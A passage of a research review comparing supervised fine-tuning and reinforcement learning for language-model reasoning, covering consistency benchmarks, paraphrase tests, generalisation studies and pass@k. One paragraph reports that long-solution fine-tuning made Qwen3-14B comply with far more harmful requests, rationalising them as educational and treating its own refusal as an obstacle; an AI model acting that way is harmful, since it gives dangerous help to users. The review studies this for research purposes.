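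The kind of feedback may explain the rest. The SFT texts spelled out which facts each rule depended on, while the RL models got feedback only on whether the final answer was right. With three possible answers, a model can often be right by luck, and the reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before. However, Liu and colleagues didn't publish how often the trained models' answers change when the same problem is run again. If the GRPO model's answers also varied more on unchanged problems, part of the difference isn't due to logical form. They also didn't publish Llama's scores from before this training, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods made it more or less consistent.

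Diagrams more than halved how often the GRPO model changed its answer. They also raised accuracy on the Mixed set by 4.1 points for GRPO, 2.4 for PPO and 1.6 for SFT, though PPO's accuracy on the original form fell very slightly. The share of problems GRPO got right on both versions rose from about 48% to 62%, so its higher consistency didn't come only from repeating mistakes.

This is limited evidence of what the language model learned, because the program that builds the diagram does much of the deduction. Aurora's diagram starts with whether she contributes to film preservation, and if she doesn't, it leads straight to "false". So the premises can't all be true unless she contributes, which answers the question. A model that could read these diagrams reliably would score close to 100%, so 73% suggests that this model used them only in part. When Liu and colleagues instead wrote the diagram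 out in the prompt for the SFT model, its accuracy on the Mixed set rose only from 63.5% to 63.9%, and it changed slightly more answers than before.

The method also needs a logical translation of each problem. When the original Llama model wrote the translations, only 73.6% had the correct structure, but GRPO still scored 65.6% on the Mixed set with diagrams, compared with 62.7% without them. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by human experts, the method raised GRPO's accuracy from 62.1% to 65.0%.

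### Paraphrases, new numbers and translations

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in competition mathematics. In *Beyond Compression*, they took 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 and 40 easier problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For each problem they made three paraphrases, three versions with changed numbers, and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Urdu and Swahili. Each model attempted the original 48 times and every other version 16 times, or 224 attempts per problem.

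They compared three stages of training in each of three model families: the base model, their own SFT of that base model on worked solutions (from DeepSeek-R1 for the Qwen3 models), and the developer's released version. Alibaba made the released Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B through off-policy and then on-policy distillation from larger models, without RL on the small models. Only the released DeepSeek-Math-7B went through GRPO, which DeepSeek started from its own SFT model rather than the SFT model in the table.

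| Family | Stage | One attempt, original wording | All three paraphrases solved | At least one paraphrase solved | At least one of 224 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.5% | 26% | 53% | 68% |
| | SFT | 38.7% | 58% | 75% | 85% |
| | Released (distilled) | 68.4% | 84% | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 12.8% | 33% | 55% | 72% |
| | SFT | 46.5% | 65% | 81% | 90% |
| | Released (distilled) | 69.6% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
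| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base | 1.1% | 5% | 22% | 45% |
| | SFT | 7.4% | 21% | 46% | 66% |
| | Released (GRPO) | 9.7% | 20% | 45% | 60% |

The share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in all three paraphrases rose from 26% to 58% and then to 84%. In the DeepSeek family, SFT raised this share from 5% to 21%, but the GRPO model did no better than the SFT model. Li and colleagues conclude that the Qwen3 releases became robust to wording and that this GRPO model did not.

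However, they count a paraphrase as solved if just one of 16 attempts is correct, so the measure depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording. It will solve a given paraphrase with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 56%. It will then solve all three paraphrases for 18% of problems and at least one for 91%, which looks like extreme sensitivity to wording even though wording has no effect. If its chance of success rises to 20% for every wording, it will solve all three for 92% of problems.

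As a control, Li and colleagues divided the 48 attempts at each original problem into three groups of 16 and treated the groups as if they were three paraphrases. The pattern was the same, with the Qwen3 models improving at each stage and the GRPO model staying within four points of the SFT model. The gains on paraphrases therefore probably reflect higher overall accuracy, and the study offers little evidence that any method made the models less sensitive to wording itself. Results on the versions with changed numbers also followed this pattern.

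The translations are better evidence that training taught something general. The SFT data were mostly in English, but SFT raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy in all eight other languages Li and colleagues tested, including Swedish, Icelandic and Tamil, which they added for this comparison. The gain was 28 points in English, 30 in Icelandic, 29 in Tamil and 23 in Spanish. A model that had learned only to match English phrases would have gained much less in Icelandic. The gain in Swahili was only 14 points, and Swahili scores remained the lowest even after distillation. Li and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which is plausible because a model that reads Swahili poorly will fail however well it reasons.

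The last column of the table is pass@224, measured across all versions of a problem. On the AMC problems, it was already between 90% and 100% for the base models, so training mainly made correct answers more frequent. On the AIME problems, it was 47% for the Qwen3-4B base model, 77% after SFT and 90% for the released model. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 55%, 83% and 90%. For DeepSeek-Math, it rose from 15% to 45% with SFT but was 37% for the GRPO model. The eight-point difference is five problems out of 60, and Li and colleagues found that it could easily be due to chance.

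With so many attempts, a model can also find the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 224 random guesses would include the right one about 20% of the time. In 48 attempts at the original problems, the SFT version of DeepSeek-Math gave an average of 29 different answers per problem, compared with 10 for the GRPO version. Part of the SFT model's lead at 224 attempts may therefore come from its more varied answers.

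### Reasoning mode and quantifiers

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested finished models on shorter problems. They wrote 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the premises are that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining. The original question is whether the ground is wet. The other four use the contrapositive ("If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"), a double negation, a negated question whose correct answer is "no", and a passive sentence. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all five correctly.

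Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. Among the changes of logical form, it scored 72.4% on contrapositives, its lowest score, and 100% on the De Morgan rewrites that some families included. It scored 98.7% on passive sentences, which change only the wording. With reasoning mode on, it got all five right in 85.4% of families and its score on contrapositives rose to 94.5%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell to 96.0%.

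GPT-5.4, the larger model, got 86.6% of families fully right with or without reasoning mode. The equal totals hide large changes in opposite directions.

| Category (50 families each) | GPT-5.4 without reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
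| The other three categories, average | 98% | 98% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy on quantifiers collapsed with reasoning mode on because it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, all of which Gu and Chen marked as wrong. It gave no other wrong answers in this category. Without reasoning mode, it had answered this way only five times. With reasoning mode on, it gave this answer to 24 of the 50 original questions, so it overused the answer on quantifier questions in general, not just on the reformulations.

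Some of that caution may have been reasonable. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that some unicorn has a horn, because there may be no unicorns. If any of the questions relied on such an inference, "Cannot be determined" would be a defensible answer. Across the other six categories combined, reasoning mode raised the share of fully correct families from 85.7% to 97.7%.

A prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking raised GPT-5.4-mini's score only from 60.3% to 61.7% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged, so the benefit of reasoning mode came from more than the instruction to write out steps. It may come from RL, but Gu and Chen can't tell, because they compared two settings of a finished model rather than two ways of training it. They tested at temperature zero (except for the reasoning model o4-mini, which has no such setting) and didn't measure how much scores vary between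 runs. Still, a rise of 25 points is too large to be noise alone.

### Why the studies rank the methods differently

SFT looks better than RL in the study by Liu and colleagues, distillation looks best in the study by Li and colleagues, and Gu and Chen found that reasoning mode usually helps. These findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly 20% of the time, whatever the wording, and each answer is independent of the others. Two of its answers would agree 68% of the time, so Liu and colleagues would call it 68% consistent. Li and colleagues would find that it solved all three paraphrases of only 0.8% of problems, and Gu and Chen would find that it got all five questions right in only 0.03% of families.

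The training also differed. Liu and colleagues trained their RL models on 1,500 problems in a single logical form. The SFT models in the Qwen3 family learned from at least 45,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong teacher that had been trained with RL. The released Qwen3 models learned from larger models in their own family, so RL may have contributed to them indirectly. None of these comparisons tests SFT against RL with the same teacher, data and starting model.

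Whether one training method seems more robust than another can depend on how we measure the drop in performance. In *LUMOS* (2026), new numbers in GSM8K problems lowered the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model from 87.6% to 83.4%, and that of an SFT model from 75.6% to 67.1%. The paper concludes that RLVR gives greater robustness, since the RLVR model lost about half as many points. But both models' error rates rose by about a third, from 12.4% to 16.6% for RLVR and from 24.4% to 32.9% for SFT. The RLVR model was clearly more accurate, but by this second measure it was about as sensitive to the change as the SFT model.

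A fair test would run each model several times on both versions of every problem, before and after training. It would report how often the model was right on both versions, wrong on both, or right on only one, and give the same figures for pairs of runs on a single version. Subtracting the single-version disagreement rate from the rate between versions would show how much disagreement the rewording or change in logical form adds. The effect of training would be the change in that difference.

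### Training models to be consistent

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to give consistent answers, points out that SFT and RL objectives score each input on its own. Neither objective therefore measures consistency between answers. A model that solves the pump problem but fails its contrapositive gets the same reward for the first answer as a model that solves both. Such a model becomes consistent only if it learns to answer both correctly.

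Researchers can directly reward a model for answering paraphrases of a question consistently. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that samples answers to several paraphrases and rewards each answer for its similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases. This works even without a known correct answer, but then it would also reward a model for repeating the same wrong answer. When correct answers are available, the method adds a reward for accuracy.

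SFT on consistent examples may be less effective. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which models fine-tuned on consistent reasoning generalised poorly to new scenarios. Such examples were also hard to produce because the models were so often inconsistent. The researchers switched to GRPO with a reward for consistency. RL can thus remedy inconsistency when consistency is rewarded, even though the GRPO models of Liu and colleagues, which were trained without such a reward, were the least consistent.

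Training a model too strongly for consistency can make it ignore changes that matter. Bao and colleagues first trained models with SFT and then on pairs of better and worse answers. These models could solve every problem in its original form but only 32.7% after a De Morgan rewrite. Adding a penalty for giving different output probabilities to equivalent versions raised accuracy on rewritten rules from 74.1% to 99.9%, but it lowered the models' sensitivity to changes that should alter the answer from 1.0 to 0.47.

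The last stage of their training corrected this with RL. A program worked out the right answer to each problem by forward chaining, and the model got a positive reward for matching it and a negative one otherwise. Half of the training problems were in their original form, and the rest had equivalent rewrites, missing rules or contradictions. An equivalent rewrite keeps the correct answer, but a missing rule can change it. The final models solved all the held-out problems in the main tests, including those with a missing rule. This shows that a reward for correct answers alone can teach a model when to keep its answer and when to change it, if the training problems include both kinds of change. The test problems came from the same template as the training problems, so the results don't show that the skill carries over to other kinds of logic.

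## Does supervised fine-tuning memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

The belief that SFT memorizes while RL generalizes comes largely from an experiment published in January. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained one model with each method on two tasks, then changed a rule in each task and tested the model again. RL raised accuracy under the changed rules, while SFT lowered it, in one case from 80.8% to 1.3%. Two studies from 2026 have since found that SFT can generalize to new subjects about as well as RL if the model trains for long enough and on suitable solutions.

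### A changed rule

In one task, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. Suppose the cards are a king, a 6, a 4 and a 2. With the king worth 10, the answer 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 is correct. With the king worth 13, the same expression makes 27, and a correct answer is 13 × 2 − 6 + 4.

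In the other task, the model followed written instructions through real streets and chose an action at each step. Its actions were compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks came in a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed what the model saw, replacing black cards with red ones and New York with other cities.

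Every run started from the same copy of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT. The comparison is therefore between RL and further SFT, with equal computation for each.

| Task | What changed in the test | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Values of jack, queen and king | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | Values of jack, queen and king | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
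| Navigation, text | Compass to relative directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | Compass to relative directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, images | Black suits to red | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, images | New York to other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The scores in the two rows with changed directions are for single steps, not whole routes. If errors were independent, a model that got 80.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route 12% of the time, and one that got 91.8% right would complete it 42%of the time.

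The 1.3% is far below what random guessing among a handful of permitted turns would score. The SFT model was probably still answering with compass directions, so it may have known where to go. But it no longer followed the instruction in the prompt, much like the models that assumed a seven-day week when a problem specified 97 days. The starting model could already use relative directions, so SFT destroyed an existing ability rather than failing to teach a new one.

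A likely reason is that the rule never varied in training. If a sentence is the same in every prompt, a model can ignore it without increasing the SFT loss, so SFT doesn't train the model to use it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of more varied prompts. But the RL model was trained with the same fixed rule and still adapted to the new one, so the lack of variation can't be the whole explanation.

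Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The scores for other cities are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that the test had only 18 routes. SFT's fall from 16.7% to 11.1% would then be a difference of one route, though RL's rise would be a difference of eleven. In the image version of the card game, SFT did worse than RL even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this. The SFT model had failed to learn the task, rather than memorising it. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards.

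They also define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples. Their main tests measure accuracy on changed tasks, so the results are more direct evidence of poor transfer than of copying.

RL had limits too. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed, because the base model rambled and the program couldn't find an answer to reward. When they started RL from a model with too much SFT, it kept applying the training rule. RL's gains also depended on repeated attempts. After each wrong answer, a checking program gave the model feedback on the error and let it try again. With up to ten attempts, RL raised accuracy under the changed card rule by 6.0 points. With one attempt, as in ordinary RLVR, the gain was only 0.5 points, so RL taught the model very little about applying a new rule in that setting.

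Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL under more realistic training in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained models on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects. The gains from RL carried over better than those from SFT, which seemed to confirm the earlier result. But the SFT models were trained only briefly and on another model's solutions, and both choices turned out to affect the outcome.

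### Why the methods might generalise differently

The simplest explanation is that RL trains a model on its own solutions, while SFT usually trains it on solutions from another source. Piskorz and colleagues varied only the source of the solutions and found a modest effect. The other two explanations describe how the source could have an effect.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) propose in *RL's Razor* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT because it changes the model less. A task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to settle on ones the model was already likely to produce. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. RL could raise its success rate to 100% while keeping A and B in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the original model would then be ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92.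 If SFT instead taught the model to use only method B, the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. If SFT taught it a method that the base model used only once in a thousand attempts, the divergence would be about 6.91. All three models would always solve this problem, but the third would have changed most and would be the most likely to have lost other abilities.

Hou and colleagues ran GRPO without the KL penalty in the RLVR objective, and their model still improved on subjects outside mathematics, so the penalty isn't needed for such gains. But they used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) ten times smaller for RL than for SFT, which could account for part of any difference in drift.

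Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a more mathematical account in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrite the SFT update in the form of an RL update. SFT moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of a target solution *y\**. The same direction can be written as an average over solutions *y* that the model samples itself:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

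The second step works because sampling produces *y\** with probability π(*y\**|*x*), and dividing by that probability cancels it. The basic RL update, called a policy gradient, has the reward *v*(*x*, *y*) in place of the fraction. So SFT is equivalent to RL with a reward of zero for every solution except the exact target text. The reward for that text is one divided by the model's probability of writing it, so it is larger when the text is less likely.

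Suppose a model makes a single choice with one correct option, which it picks with probability *p*. Training pushes on that option's raw score, from which the model computes its probabilities. The average push is 1 − *p* for SFT, *p*(1 − *p*) for the basic policy gradient, and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for GRPO with large groups.

| Probability of the correct option | SFT | Basic policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
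| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

SFT gives the most weight to tokens that the model considers unlikely. This helps when the text is right and the model is wrong, but many of the unlikely tokens in someone else's solution reflect only a difference in style, and SFT weights those just as heavily. Wu and colleagues propose multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels this inverse weighting. However, the model then learns more slowly from steps it would not have produced itself.

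The derivation is exact, but it describes the size of the updates and doesn't prove that large updates harm generalisation. It predicts that SFT will behave more like RL when the training text is close to what the model would write anyway.

### Longer training

Short training runs can give a misleading picture of SFT. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced the earlier finding. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long solution by Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer. After one pass through the data, or 80 updates, the model was much better at mathematics, slightly better at code and science, and worse at following instructions. They then trained it for seven more passes. The table shows averages over three runs.

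| Updates | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Every score fell at first and then rose above its starting point. Between the first pass and the last, the mathematics score rose by only 5 points, while science rose by 17 and code by 12. Stopping training when the mathematics score levelled off would have missed most of the transfer.

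Scores may have dipped early on because the model had learned to write long answers but not to finish them. After 20 updates, it wrote 23 times as much per science question as before. Its answers to MMLU-Pro questions averaged 27,300 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, so many were probably cut off. Some of the recovery would then come from learning to stop. This doesn't explain why the final scores were so far above the base model's, because the base model had finished most of its science answers in about a thousand tokens.

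Scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics, when training used twice as many passes and a high learning rate that never decreased. But eight passes through the same problems helped, even though such repetition might seem likely to cause memorisation. In another comparison, Ren and colleagues kept the number of updates at 640 and the batch size at 32. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%.

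### Better solutions and stronger models

Ren and colleagues also changed the training text while keeping the model and schedule the same. One set had only the short summary that followed each long solution. Another had solutions to the same problems written by people, who often kept them short and sometimes skipped steps. A third replaced mathematics with Countdown, in which the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and used long solutions written by Qwen3-32B.

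| Training text for Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, short summaries | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, solutions by people | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
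| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, even mathematics. Studies that use such data will find that SFT generalises badly. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions, but familiarity is another possible explanation. A Qwen3 model wrote the short summaries, so they were probably closer to what another Qwen3 model would write, and the mechanisms above predict that familiar text does less damage. The same contrast appeared in InternLM2.5-20B, which is from a different model family. Its code score fell from 17.6% to 3.9% after training on the human-written solutions, but was 17.9% after training on the summaries. A shared model family is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though both models may simply find machine-written text more familiar.

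The most surprising result comes from Countdown, which is nearly the same game as the one Chu and colleagues used. In their study, the model kept using the old card values after SFT. Here, SFT on the game nearly tripled the score on a mathematics competition and raised the science score by 11 points. An important difference is that these solutions showed the model how to search by trying a combination, checking it, and going back to try another. Chu and colleagues used no such long reasoning. Unlike the value of a king, which is useful only in one game, the habit of checking and going back works on any subject.

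It is less clear whether this counts as learning deduction. Countdown teaches no new rule of inference needed for competition problems, so the model must have learned the mathematics earlier. It may have learned from Countdown when to use that mathematics and how to work on a problem for longer. After Countdown training, its AIME answers were more than twice as long as the base model's.

Weaker models gained less from the same data. The next table shows scores before and after training on the long mathematics solutions.

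| Model | MATH-500 | Code | Science | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per science answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9% → 56.2% | 9.1% → 7.0% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 22.0% → 33.7% | 28,200 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% → 86.2% | 20.6% → 24.4% | 14.6% → 37.9% | 35.5% → 64.8% | 18,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% → 90.1% | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 48.5% | 55.2% → 69.5% | 14,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% → 95.1% | 37.5% → 55.1% | 41.8% → 63.3% | 61.8% → 74.4% | 9,000 |

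The smallest model imitated the style of careful reasoning. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. The largest model checked each candidate once, confirmed the result another way and answered. Ren and colleagues compared how well the two models predicted the training solutions. The largest model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a change of direction. The smallest could predict the calculations but was worse at predicting when the solution would switch approaches.

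Some of these gains come from learning to give a usable answer, not from better reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The 4B base model scored 14.6%, which means it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on the short summaries, which teach a model to answer but not to reason at length, raised its score to 38.2%. That was slightly more than the long solutions did, so long reasoning added nothing to this model's science score. The 14B model scored 48.3% after training on the summaries and 63.3% after training on the long solutions, so about 15 points of its gain came from the long reasoning.

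The training also made the models less safe. Before SFT, Qwen3-14B gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of harmful requests. This rose to 53.7% after training on long mathematics solutions, but only to 23.3% after training on the short summaries. The model would begin with a warning, argue that the request was educational, and then comply. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. If so, the habit that helped with science questions also carried over to harmful requests.

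### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Studies usually train models with SFT and RL on the same questions, which gives RL several times as many solutions to learn from. To remove this advantage, Hou and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per question to train Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems, then built SFT datasets that matched this run in four ways.

| What SFT matched | Solutions in the SFT dataset |
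|---|---|
| Questions, one correct solution for each where available | About 15,000 |
| Questions that the model solved at least once during RL | About 10,000 |
| Correct rollouts | 39,623 |
| All rollouts, right and wrong | 138,264 |

They made each dataset twice, once with solutions from the finished RL model and once with solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. SFT matched or approached RL in mathematics even with the smallest datasets. The differences appeared in the average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, where RL scored 43.8.

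| Who wrote the SFT solutions | Average with questions matched | Average with all rollouts matched |
|---|---|---|
| The RL model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% the RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

SFT did as well as RL when it had as many solutions and the RL model had written most of them. With solutions from the stronger model alone, nine times as much data closed only about a fifth of the gap. This fits the prediction that familiar text does less damage. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, scoring 42.5 with RL, 42.1 with SFT on the RL model's solutions, and 39.7 with SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions.

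Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise even better than RL, but the lead of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error, which covers only the choice of test questions and not the variation between training runs. The comparison shows that a model can learn what another model learned through RL by imitating enough examples, but it doesn't show that SFT could replace RL, because the model that wrote those examples had to be trained with RL first.

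In the largest dataset, 71% of the solutions had wrong answers, and SFT imitated them along with the rest. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct solutions, the average hardly changed (43.4 instead of 43.7). They argue that this is because most of the steps in a wrong solution are sound. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample, and Qwen2.5-32B in 82%. Their explanation is plausible, but the result also fits the possibility that the models were learning how to set out an answer more than how to deduce one.

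More solutions also meant more training, and Ren and colleagues had found that short training at a low learning rate hides transfer. Hou and colleagues trained for one pass at the learning rate that looked worst in that study. To check whether the extra training explained the gain, they repeated a smaller number of different solutions while keeping the amount of training roughly constant. General reasoning got worse, so variety mattered as well as duration. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that eight passes through 2,500 problems beat one pass through 20,000. The two studies used different models, learning rates and tests, and neither result explains the other.

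To find out what the extra solutions contributed, Hou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the methods used in each solution, such as parity arguments or the pigeonhole principle. The rollouts from RL training contained 137 of the 138 methods it found. A dataset with eight solutions per question from the RL model contained 132, and one with a single solution per question contained 101. The researchers argue that rare methods are what carry over to other subjects. In two tests outside mathematics, a model trained without the rarer methods used them less often and answered fewer questions correctly when it did use them.

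They also prove a version of this for a very small network. RL teaches the network all the correct methods for a question equally, while SFT reliably teaches a method only if it is common enough in the data. The proof assumes that the network already links each clue to its answer and starts out equally likely to use each method. A real base model is much more likely to use some methods than others, so RL may never sample a rare method often enough to reinforce it.

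### Reasoning or answer format?

Some of the scores behind these averages are too low to measure reasoning. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10%. A model can do this much worse than chance only if the scoring program usually fails to find its answer. The training prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and the model may have kept doing so when the test required another format.

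Hou and colleagues measured 9.2% for the base model. Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model, using a prompt that asked for the letter of the answer in a box. Since the parameters were the same, the difference of about 26 points must come almost entirely from how they asked and scored the questions.

MMLU-Pro and a variant, MMLU-Pro+, are two of the twelve tests. The SFT models did very badly on both, so leaving out these two tests changes the comparison.

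| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of twelve tests | Average without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, solutions by the RL model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% the RL model and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, solutions by Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the best mixture almost disappears, even though these SFT models saw only one solution per question. Much of the gap that Hou and colleagues closed with more data was therefore probably due to answer format. Raising only the two MMLU-Pro scores to the RL model's level would have accounted for 3.7 of the 5.0 points that SFT on the RL model's solutions gained from the larger dataset. The evidence about rare methods has the same weakness, because it comes from these two tests.

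RL's own gain is also open to question. Four of the twelve tests account for nearly 90% of its improvement over the base model. Two are the MMLU-Pro tests, and another is BIG-Bench Hard, where the base model scored only 10.9% even though many questions offer just a few options. On GPQA-Diamond, RL raised the score from 22.7% to 30.3%, and on four of the other tests it changed the score by less than one point. The model may have become better at general reasoning, but the twelve-test average exaggerates how much.

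Failing to answer in the required form is still a failure to generalise, and it affected SFT more than RL. The compass directions in the navigation task are a similar case, since the model also stuck to a form of answer from training. But this is a failure to follow instructions, and it is little evidence of whether a model can draw a valid conclusion. Researchers could separate formatting errors from reasoning errors by having a person or a second model read each answer, whatever its form, and by reporting how often the scoring program found no answer.

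### Which variables decide the outcome?

RL does not always generalise better than SFT, even when both start from the same model and questions. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with SFT and with GRPO, an RL method, using the same batch size, length limit and number of updates. SFT scored higher on every reasoning test.

| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Code | Science | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
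| Base model | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 86.6% | 19.7% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 70.9% |

This doesn't make SFT the better method. It had a strong teacher, while GRPO had only the model's own attempts and gained just five points on AIME, which suggests that the RL run was far from finished. Ren and colleagues also warn against a general ranking. A fairer measure is how much each method gained elsewhere for each point gained in mathematics. By this measure, SFT's gains were at least as general as RL's. For each point gained on MATH-500, SFT gained 1.2 points in science and 1.0 in code, while GRPO gained 1.1 and 0.7.

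The source and content of the training text seem to matter more than the method. Training on long solutions that show the search for an answer transfers better than training on short ones, and text close to the model's own does less harm than unfamiliar text. In RL the model writes its own training text, whereas in SFT someone has to supply text close to what the model would write. The model also has to be strong enough to learn more than the style of a long solution, and it has to train long enough to get past an early dip in performance. Accuracy on familiar problems is a poor measure of transfer because it can level off before most of the transfer appears.

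RL's clearest remaining advantage is that it tends to preserve existing abilities. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, it never lowered a score in the main comparisons, while SFT lowered all six. But a model that keeps its abilities can still be sensitive to changes in a problem. In *LUMOS*, new numbers raised the error rates of the RLVR and SFT models by about the same proportion, and the results on rewording depended on more than the training method.

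The test with changed card values is the most relevant to deduction, because the model has to reason from a changed premise. RL helped only a little there, even with several attempts. The broader tests of science, code and general knowledge show that training on mathematics can improve performance on other tasks, but they mix inference with recall and following instructions, so they can't show that either method taught a model to apply a rule wherever it holds.

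## Does reinforcement learning add ability, or make existing ability more reliable?

RLVR rewards only solutions that the model already writes some of the time. It may therefore teach the model nothing new and only help it solve almost every time a problem it used to solve once in fifty attempts. An experiment from April 2025 seemed to confirm this. Given enough attempts, base models solved more problems than the same models did after RL. Researchers still disagree about what that result means.

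### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Since *p* is unknown, researchers sample *n* solutions to each problem, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of *k* from the *n* would include a correct one:

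$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Suppose 2 of 10 sampled solutions are correct. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten, 56 leave out both correct solutions, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed success rate of 20% in the simpler formula would give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On average, that method underestimates the true value.

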